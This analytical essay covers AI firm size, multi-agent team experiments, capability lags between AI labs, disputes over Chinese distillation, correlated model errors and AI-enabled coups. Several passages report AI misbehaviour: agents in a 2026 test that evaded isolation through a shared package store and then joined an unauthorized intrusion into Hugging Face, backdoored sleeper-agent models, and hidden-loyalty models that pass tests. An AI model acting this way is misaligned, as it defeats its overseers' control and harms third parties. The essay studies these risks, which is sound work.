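Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, developed a model in which the limit on size can disappear altogether. They separate competence, which is skill at tasks such as coding and writing, from coordination, which is the ability to work well with others. In their main example, output per worker is highest when the number of workers is:

m = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

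Here y is the workers' average coordination score. A score of 0.75 gives a best firm size of 6, a score of 0.99 gives 174, and a score of 0.999 gives 1,749. At a score of 1 there is no best size, because a bigger firm always produces more per worker. Competence does not appear in the formula, because doubling everyone's competence doubles output at every size and leaves the best size unchanged.

Exceeding the best size reduces output only slightly here as well. Twelve specialists in two firms of six produce 165.3 units in total, and the same twelve in one firm produce 158.9, about 4% less.

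If AI's score rises above 1, one giant firm ends up supplying nearly all of any sufficiently large market. Small markets can still support small firms, because a giant cannot use its advantage without enough demand. Firms may shrink at first, as each manager gets more done with AI, and then grow suddenly when coordination crosses the threshold.

Imas and colleagues stress that these results follow from their assumptions and are not forecasts. Two assumptions matter a great deal for a dominant project. Firms can rent as many copies of the AI as they like at a fixed price, so chips never run short. Every firm can also rent the same AI, so a newcomer could replace the giant if it raised its prices, and the giant therefore earns no monopoly profit. A laboratory that kept its best model to itself would be short of chips but safe from such newcomers. Imas and colleagues expect regulation, limited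 capacity, rigid supply contracts and competition among AI providers to prevent a single giant firm in practice.

### Copies as employees

Dwarkesh Patel's essay on fully automated companies, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), describes how AI might lower coordination costs. Patel thought even people who expected human-level AI soon were paying too much attention to how intelligent each model would be. He expected a larger advantage from AI workers being software, because a company can copy them, merge them, run more of them, or distill them by training one model on the outputs of another.

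According to Imas and colleagues, human organizations run into trouble because people have limited attention and memory, know many things they cannot easily explain, and have their own careers to think about. Copies of one model might avoid much of this. They have the same training, so they are likely to interpret an instruction the same way. One copy can give another its complete files and notes instead of a summary, and it has no career to protect by hiding bad news. Williamson's losses would then almost disappear. If each layer carried out 99.9% of what the layer above intended, 99.4% of the original intent would remain after six steps, compared with 53% in the earlier example.

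Such a company would resemble one of Shulman's superorganisms of loyal ems. But several problems would remain.

Attention would still be scarce, because reading uses computing power. If 10,000 agents each write 1,000 words an hour, they produce 10 million words an hour. If every agent read all of it, they would read 100 billion words an hour in total. The company could give its top managers summaries instead, but some information would again be lost.

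Copies would also drift apart as they learned different jobs, an objection Hanson made to Shulman. A copy that runs a factory in Brazil and one that manages the company's cash may give opposite advice, and their identical training does not settle which is right. AI would help most with local knowledge that already exists as data, and least with facts that nobody has recorded or that change before anyone can use them.

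Because copies share blind spots, their errors would not cancel out as those of 100 independent human buyers might.

The people who own the company may also disagree. In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history on the Effective Altruism Forum, the first companies without human workers are mostly gimmicks, partly run by human boards, and not very successful. Automated management then spreads quickly in the story, but many companies keep a human board. Founders, investors and officials could still fight over what the agents should do. Obedient agents might make these fights worse, because whoever won would control the whole organization at once.

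### Experiments on teams of agents

Most experiments have tested small teams. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 traces (records of what agents wrote and did) from seven software frameworks for running teams of language models. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: tasks or roles that were poorly specified or not followed, agents that misunderstood or ignored one another, and results that were not checked properly. Imas and colleagues report that the teams failed on between 41% and 87% of tasks. One agent working alone might have failed too, so a high failure rate does not prove that teamwork was the problem. But Cemri and colleagues found that teams often did barely better than single agents on popular benchmarks, and argued that better models would not be enough without better organization.

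Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents and teams directly. They ran 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organizing a team, and gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget. Averaged over everything, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied enormously:

| Task | Best team compared with one agent | Worst team compared with one agent |
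|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among several agents. One can study news and regulation, a second can read company filings, a third can look at operations, and a coordinator can combine their findings. Making an object in Minecraft does not divide well. A single agent looks up the recipe, arranges the materials and makes the object. A team of agents assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check materials that every agent could already see, and the team used up its budget on messages.

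Communication also grew faster than team size. Kim and colleagues found that total reasoning steps rose roughly as the 1.7th power of team size, so doubling a team roughly tripled the steps. They estimated that a team of ten would need about 157 steps, compared with about seven for a single agent. Steps per agent therefore grew a little more slowly than the c·n term in the cost model but much faster than a logarithm. However, the curve comes from very small teams, and even their largest test used only nine agents.

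The best team size did not clearly increase with model capability. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer when teams had no coordinator. Using a team generally stopped helping once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks, because there was less left to improve. These results fit the claim by Imas and colleagues that competence alone does not increase the best team size.

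Kim and colleagues report that agents working separately, with nobody checking their answers, amplified errors 17.2 times, a figure that Imas and colleagues repeat. It is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause, but the teams failed at tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents did.

The fixed budget matters more. Each trial allowed an average of about 4,800 tokens, or a few thousand words of reasoning, however many agents shared them. A company that hires another worker normally pays for that worker's time as well. The experiment therefore shows when dividing a small budget among more agents helps, but it is weaker evidence about adding agents and computing power together.

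Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested larger teams by having between one and 32 agents build eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system. Total tokens rose with every increase in team size, so a single agent used the fewest. Tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose. This resembles the U-shaped curve in the cost model, but that curve shows the cost of each unit produced, and here every team produced one application. Larger teams might still have been worthwhile if they produced better software, but the test did not measure quality. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) suggests a more useful comparison between two designs that differ by one agent, to see whether the extra agent is worth its cost.

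The largest teams of AI agents in 2026 had hundreds or thousands of members. Imas and colleagues describe how OpenAI ran thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems. OpenAI's researchers found that training agents to cooperate can easily go wrong, because the agents settle into working separately instead of dividing the job. One of the researchers, Noam Brown, attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents and the rest to single agents working for longer. Imas and colleagues also cite experiments in which adding agents produced about half the gain of giving one agent more time to reason.

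Another case from the same paper suggests that agents can coordinate on a large scale even when their developers do not want them to. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a shared store of software packages and used it as a message board. They posted 70,000 messages and came to share false beliefs about how the test would grade them. About 700 agents then took part in an unauthorized intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as a failure of coordination, which it was for the developer, but the agents organized a joint operation larger than most companies could staff. A project with such agents would have to spend heavily on controlling them, even if the agents had little trouble working with one another.

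None of these experiments tested anything like a whole company. Benchmark tasks are short and have clear goals, whereas a company has to choose its goals, keep going for years and deal with customers and regulators. The experiments also didn't compare one large organization with several smaller ones that trade with each other, which is what Coase's argument is about. The results are good evidence that coordination limited AI teams in 2025 and 2026, but weak evidence that it will keep limiting them, because developers have only begun to train agents for teamwork. A rival with similar agents would also benefit from any improvement, so better coordination favors one project mainly if that project gets it first or has far more computing power to use it with.

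### Economies of scale in AI

Even if coordination costs stay high, other costs favor large AI companies. A natural monopoly is a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than two or more. Water supply is the usual example, since a second network of pipes would be wasteful. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) lists reasons AI might be similar, including economies of scale, the advantages of being first, and limited supplies of data, computing power and talent.

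The cost of training a model is mostly the same whether it has a thousand customers or a billion. Developers rarely publish this cost, so suppose that training costs $5 billion a year and serving each customer costs $150. One developer with 100 million customers has to charge $200 each to cover its costs. If two developers split those customers and each trains its own model, they have to charge $250, which gives a single supplier a strong advantage. With a billion customers, though, a single developer has to charge $155 and two have to charge $160, and many buyers would pay about 3% more to avoid depending on one company.

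A growing market therefore makes room for more developers, unless each developer also spends more on training. If each developer's training budget rose to $50 billion in the larger market, the prices would again be $200 and $250. Frontier developers have kept increasing their spending to stay competitive, so growth in demand may not bring in many new developers. In the cost model, training is part of F. If F rises by a factor of 100 and AI cuts c by the same factor, the lowest-cost firm size rises from 100 units to 10,000. A market for 100,000 units would then have room for ten efficient firms instead of 1,000.

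Serving customers uses chips and electricity, which makes AI less of a natural monopoly than ordinary software. A company can produce another copy of a word processor at almost no cost, but it needs more hardware for its AI to answer more questions. If chips are scarce, a leader that tries to serve everyone may drive up its own costs.

User data could give the leader a growing advantage, because more customers provide more feedback, which helps improve the model and attracts more customers. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models this loop and finds a threshold above which the market tends toward monopoly and below which several companies can compete. The threshold depends on how strongly feedback improves a model and how quickly that feedback loses value. The paper argues that markets favored competition when developers relied on fixed public datasets, and that training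 on people's ratings and on AI-generated data pushes the industry over the threshold.

User ratings fit this argument better than generated data, because a developer with few customers can still generate data with its own models and chips. No single company had come to dominate the market by October 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI had similar numbers of paying businesses in Ramp's records. Feedback may still give both companies an advantage over smaller ones.

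Access to chips is harder to judge. A developer that can pay for large orders years in advance may leave few chips for newcomers. But a chip maker has a reason to keep several developers in business, because a single buyer could demand lower prices. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on bottlenecks in the AI supply chain, warns against treating a large market share as proof of market power, since a company may have gained customers by being better. *AI and the Economy* (2026) points out that AI also makes it easier to start a company in many industries. A small firm can now rent abilities that used to require a large staff, but training a leading model costs much more than renting one.

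## How quickly rivals catch up with the leader

A project that finds a better way to train models or organize agents keeps that advantage only until its rivals find or copy it. The diffusion lag is the time between the first system reaching a capability and the next developers' systems reaching it. On public tests in 2026, this lag ranged from almost nothing between the two leading American companies to about eight months between those companies and the best Chinese developers.

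### How capabilities spread

Published research reaches every developer at once, including the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up by copying them. A follower that fully understood a rival's new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would move ahead in that time. Some methods, including the transformer design behind today's language models, also save more computing power in larger training runs, so they help the biggest developers most.

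Rivals can also work out a method once they know it is possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several laboratories built similar models within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. But rediscovery takes a lot of trial and error. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they cannot simply copy other developers' methods.

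Researchers who change jobs take unpublished methods with them, which can help rivals catch up. But researchers also move from rivals to the leaders, which pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Open-weight models spread capabilities further because anyone with the hardware can run them or train them for new purposes. This spread depends on developers continuing to publish model weights. Baidu opened its models after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has leaned toward closed releases and Meta has gone back and forth.

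Theft could be the fastest way for rivals to catch up, because a stolen model works immediately. Christiano had this in mind when he predicted that a model held back for safety would probably leak. Good security slows theft, and a shortage of chips limits how much a thief can use a stolen model, since a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips can run only about a tenth as many copies.

Distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's outputs, helps followers more than any other channel, and it is cheap. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 model. At the June 2026 price of Claude Opus 4.8, that much output would cost $100,000.

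But distillation has limits. R1 solved 79.8% of problems from a mathematics contest. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9%. Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than on other work, and they need practice by trial and error to reason well in new settings. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage in computing power several times smaller but does not eliminate it.

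### Measured lags

Epoch AI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have measured how far rivals are behind the leader.

| Comparison | Measured by | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models | Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Chinese and US models | Epoch AI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
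| DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 and US models | CAISI | June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks | UK AISI | June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The results depend partly on what counts as catching up. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model's score on its capabilities index and looked for the last date when the best closed model was not clearly better. Its test was lenient, counting the open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the scores. If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the average lag rises from four months to six. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, which beat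 GPT-5's 150 but not the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier.

The choice of tests affects the estimated gap even more. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro matched American models that were two months old. CAISI included tests that DeepSeek could not have trained on and found that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of converting programs from one language to another, but 90% to 96% on a well-known set of science questions. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models 8–10 months behind on private tests and 4–6 months behind on public ones. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the matter, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, and the second analysis supports its finding. Eight months is therefore a better estimate than four for general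 ability.

Stanford's AI Index for 2026 gives a much smaller gap of 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). This is consistent with a lag of several months, because two models that both answer most of a test correctly get similar scores even if one is much better at hard problems. CAISI avoids some of this effect by estimating ability from the odds of solving each task. By its figures, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

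The gap can be even wider on the tasks that matter most for power. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* tested Moonshot's next model on 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser. The strongest models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. It still completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so a model can be dangerous even when it is well behind the leaders.

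The lag is not clearly growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's estimate for open-weight models was three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and has since grown slightly. UK AISI's estimate for cyber tasks fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months.

### The leading laboratories

The top American companies are much closer to one another. In spring 2026, the best scores on Epoch AI's index were 159.4 for OpenAI, 156.6 for Google, 156.2 for Anthropic and 155.1 for Meta, and the uncertainty in each score was larger than the differences between them. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the closest Google had been to the frontier since February.

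The November edition of *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Argon then trailed by eight points, as much as the average open-weight leader had in the spring. Gaps between the top laboratories can therefore change a lot within weeks, depending on which one released a model last.

These scores are good evidence that at least two companies, and probably three or four, could build a leading model in 2026. Many more companies are followers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American leaders with dozens of capable Chinese companies that take turns leading their group. If one of them fails, others can replace it, but having many followers does not make any of them faster.

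### Who has the computing power

About 72% of the world's AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Shares for individual laboratories are much harder to establish, and Epoch AI says it has too little data on total computing budgets even to compare the two countries' developers over time. It estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that OpenAI outspent them by even more.

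The country figures are based on where chips were delivered, not on who uses them. Chinese developers can rent computing power abroad or buy smuggled chips, so their real share may be above 10%. The American share is divided among competitors. A laboratory that controlled a third of it would have 24% of the world's total. That is more than twice China's share, but its American rivals together might have as much or more.

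Shares of AI computing capacity can change quickly because much of the stock of chips is new. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. If that pace had always held, about half of all the capacity ever installed would be less than nine months old. A country that lost access to new chips would soon fall far behind, and one that gained access could make up ground within a year or two. Epoch AI expects export controls and the slow growth of Chinese chip production to keep the gap from narrowing much for two or three years, but is less sure about what happens after that.

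### The distillation dispute

If followers keep up mainly by distilling the leaders' models, the leaders could extend their lead by cutting off access to those models. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies claimed that distillation is "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI, as quoted in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, The Next Web, 2026).

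In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, probably with their government's knowledge, through shared subscriptions and resellers that hid where the requests came from. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of output from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The agencies also called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of getting the distilled data. They advised American companies to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers.

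The agencies give some dates that cannot be right. They say DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but their list of sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. This does not refute the main accusation, but it is a reason to be cautious about the details.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a normal practice that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The foreign ministry called the accusations smears, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). The commerce ministry had already said in July that many American companies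 distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

In November, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industry. In one 2024 project, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual training examples for an Alibaba model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

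Reuters also described talks in Chengdu in July, where US officials warned that some of this activity could be theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials said they were open to acting against theft but made no firm commitments. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

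The second view fits Epoch AI's analysis better, because distillation alone probably cannot make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, though it may account for much of the followers' progress. Tighter restrictions will partly test this, since the lag should grow if Chinese developers depend heavily on American outputs. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that export controls, China's immature chip industry and the crackdown on distillation could lead to a lag of up to nine months, only slightly longer than the one CAISI measured in April. It would be hard to tell how much of any increase came from the crackdown, because Washington tightened its chip controls again in November.

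### Models that nobody outside can test

All these measurements compare models that outsiders can use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Many employees doubt that the strongest models can be released safely, and some want the companies to keep future ones for internal use.

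A simple formula shows how much this could distort the gap:

true lag = public lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

Suppose a Chinese developer releases a model one month after finishing it, and that model matches an American model released eight months earlier. The public lag is eight months, but if the American company held its model for five months before releasing it, the true lag is 12 months. Between two American companies that hold their models equally long, the public lag would be about the same as the true lag. But if one of them stopped releasing its best models, its rivals would seem to catch up even as they fell further behind.

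Rivals also find it harder to catch up when the leader does not release its models. They cannot query the models to distill them, and may not know what the models can do. They would have to rely on theft, hiring the leader's staff, or discovering the same methods themselves.

Delaying a model's training gives rivals time to catch up, whereas delaying its release only makes them look closer than they are. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

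### Why a constant lag can hide a growing gap

When progress speeds up, a follower can stay six months behind the leader while the gap in capability grows much larger. Suppose the leader's capability has been doubling every six months and suddenly starts doubling every month. Over the next six months, the leader's capability increases 64-fold. The follower repeats the leader's previous six months, so its capability only doubles. The leader goes from being 2 times as capable as the follower to 64 times as capable, although the lag is still six months.

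| Lag | Capability doubles every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 4 months | 1.6 times | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 4 times | 64 times |
| 8 months | 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 256 times |

Faster AI progress may have begun, on a small scale, to widen the gap between the leader and a follower that stays the same number of months behind. The best scores on Epoch AI's index rose by about 1.1 points a month from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, and by about 2.2 points a month from then until Claude Fable 5.2 in November. A follower six months behind would have trailed by about 7 points in the first period and 13 in the second. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each point has raised research productivity by about 9%. At that rate, AI would have made the leader's research about 1.8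 times as productive as the follower's in the first period and about 3 times as productive in the second. These numbers are rough because they depend on a few models' scores.

Rivals might take longer to catch up if the leaders' AI speeds up the leaders' own research, as Epoch AI points out. But if progress slowed again for lack of chips or ideas, a rival six months behind would nearly catch up six months later. The lead would then matter only if the leader had used those months to do something its rivals could not undo.

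Public scores support the claim that the leading AI developer now has several close competitors. They are much weaker evidence about a period when AI does most AI research, because rivals have so far kept up while people chose most research directions and companies sold their best models fairly soon after developing them.

### Earlier technology races

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes a table of when different countries acquired strategically important technologies. He reasoned that if a takeoff lasts only days or weeks, which is shorter than the usual lag between such projects, two projects are unlikely to go through it together. If it lasts many years, several probably will. The first two countries in five of these races were the United States and the Soviet Union:

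| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Human in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 1 month |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |

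Current lags in AI are at the short end of this range. In the historical cases, as in AI, the length of a lag depends on what counts as catching up. The Soviet device of 1953 got most of its energy from fission, and the Soviet Union did not test a full two-stage hydrogen bomb until November 1955, three years after the American one. The first American in space made a 15-minute flight that did not reach orbit. John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth ten months after Yuri Gagarin did.

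The atomic bomb is also a useful precedent for AI theft. Soviet spies obtained detailed American designs, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium. Someone who steals an AI system may similarly be limited by access to chips, although chips are easier to rent abroad than reactors.

The comparison is weakest on the points that matter most for a takeoff. Each date in the table marks a single threshold, and once the Soviet Union had crossed it, an American head start of a few years counted for less. AI has no single threshold of this kind, so a follower that reaches the leader's old level may find that the leader has moved much further ahead. An AI system can also help its owner design the next one, which an atomic bomb could not do.

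## Whether many AI systems mean many people in charge

If rivals stay within a few months of the leader, there will be many advanced AI systems. That does not settle how many people or bodies will direct them. There can be one or many systems and one or many principals, which gives four combinations:

| | One principal | Many principals |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system | A government runs its army, police and factories through a single AI, and nobody else has anything comparable | Five governments share an AI that watches for missile launches, and all five must agree to change its instructions |
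| Many AI systems | A company runs a million copies of its model, and its chief executive decides what they all work on | Competing companies sell different models to businesses and governments around the world |

The number of AI systems and the number of principals can change independently. A company that runs a million copies of an AI under one principal would still have one principal if it ran a single copy. Five governments that share control of one AI could admit a sixth without building a second AI.

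Today's world is in the bottom right of the table. Hadshar (2025) notes in *Extreme power concentration* that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. The world could move to the bottom left without any fall in the number of AI systems.

### Copies with one developer

The number of principals depends on whose instructions the AI systems would follow in a conflict. If 10,000 firms rent the same model, each firm tells its own copies what to do, but the developer decides what the model will refuse, can retrain it overnight, and can cut off any customer. The firms are in charge only as long as the developer does not want to use the model against them. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers is in a stronger position, since the developer cannot change or withdraw that copy.

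In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher now at Anthropic, argued that advanced AI systems might be very similar even if they had many owners. Since a developer can run thousands of copies of a model as soon as training ends, most organizations would find it cheaper to license that model than to train their own. Those that still trained their own, such as a government unwilling to depend on a foreign model, would probably copy the method that had already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers would then use the first system to help build later ones, which would inherit many of its characteristics. Less careful developers might eventually build advanced systems too, but Hubinger expected those systems to be too far behind to matter.

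He was most concerned about alignment. If the systems were similar enough, they would probably be all well aligned or all badly aligned. Badly aligned systems could cooperate easily and wait until they could all act together, so people would get little warning. Many owners could then lose control at the same time.

One commenter replied that developers may use the same algorithms but adapt their models to different jobs with different data, which could give the models different aims. Hubinger thought such adaptation would matter less once a model was general enough, because it would only point the model toward a particular task. The commenter's better objection was that people are built very much alike and still fail to cooperate. Two copies of one chess program still try to beat each other, and two copies of one AI model could do the same for rival owners. Similarity between the systems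 threatens their owners only if the systems share aims that conflict with the owners' instructions.

### How similar different companies' models are

Researchers have mostly studied whether models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Coming from the same company raised agreement by only two to seven percentage points. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

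Newer models show the same pattern, though some of the samples are small. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong answer to 10 of the 15 science questions they both got wrong, about twice the rate expected by chance. The result for the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 was not statistically significant. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 also agreed on false statements more often than they would by chance.

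Shared mistakes make it less useful to ask several models for advice. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. A standard formula gives the number of independent forecasters that *n* correlated ones are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The three models' errors have an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Three people whose errors had an average correlation of 0.2, in the middle of the range Spiro cites for human forecasters, would be equivalent to about 2.1.

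But this comparison probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro calculates each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if all they had in common was not knowing the answers.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises a more general form of this problem. Two independent students will both tend to fail the hardest questions on an exam. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the apparent correlation between models shrank, and some of it became slightly negative. However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, the correlation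 between those models almost disappeared, but it returned as they added models from other companies. They could not tell whether the models were independent or so similar that the method hid the correlation.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to identify models that make different mistakes. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, including GPT-5.6 and a Grok model, and measured how much better two models' answers compressed together than separately, since text with shared patterns compresses better. They then compared the models' mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks, using a score that is 0 for independent models and 1 for the greatest possible agreement. The score was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing patterns and 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing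 models with dissimilar writing patterns might therefore roughly halve the excess agreement, but not remove it. The score accounts for tempting wrong answers but not for some questions being harder than others, so Jo and colleagues' objection still partly applies.

The evidence from creative writing is also disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found average similarities of 71% to 82% between different models' answers to open-ended requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that two answers to the same request will look similar even if they contain different ideas. In its tests, 20–32% of such pairs passed the 0.8 threshold that Jiang and colleagues used for strong similarity. But pairs in the first paper's data passed it two to three times as often, and 80% of the newer models' metaphors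 about time compared it to a river. Different instructions reliably made the answers more varied.

These studies show that using several suppliers protects against error less than their number suggests. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that a shared failure can look like confirmation, because every reviewer confidently gives the same answer. The problem also arises when AI systems check each other. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models gave higher marks to models that make similar mistakes, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct, but only 67% of those from a more accurate outside model.

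The studies are much weaker evidence for Hubinger's fear. Models that give the same wrong answers do not necessarily have the same aims, and their shared errors do not give anyone control of a rival's AI.

### Rulers who no longer need people

AI could also reduce the number of people in charge by replacing those whose cooperation rulers need. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Davidson argued that the Industrial Revolution helped democracy emerge because countries with educated, free citizens did better. If AI does the work, a country can stay competitive without such citizens.

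Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar applied this reasoning to seizures of power in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. They argued that one person or a very small group might be able to carry out such a coup, even in an established democracy. A coup that relies on people can fail because soldiers refuse to fire, officials delay, or someone involved warns the public. If a coup needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the plotters have about one chance in 23,000 of keeping it secret. If obedient AI systems replace all but 20 of those people, the chance rises to about 82%.

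A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. The leaders of an AI company could instead give its models a hidden loyalty to themselves. Such a model would behave normally in tests and serve its customers well, but act for the company's leaders when it had the chance. If the army, the police and several ministries all used that model, their AI systems would appear to serve separate institutions but would all be loyal to the company's leaders. The model could also pass its loyalty on to models it helped train, so the leaders might need to plant it only once.

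Training a model to have a hidden loyalty is already partly possible. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. But a date is a simple trigger, and a hidden loyalty would have to guide a model through situations its makers had not foreseen, without being detectable by anyone who examined the model.

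Davidson and his coauthors also worried that a few officials or executives could use exclusive access to a model to find weaknesses in computer systems, design weapons or plan each step of a takeover. A small number of employees at Anthropic and OpenAI already have this kind of access to unreleased models, though nothing suggests that current models would be enough for a coup.

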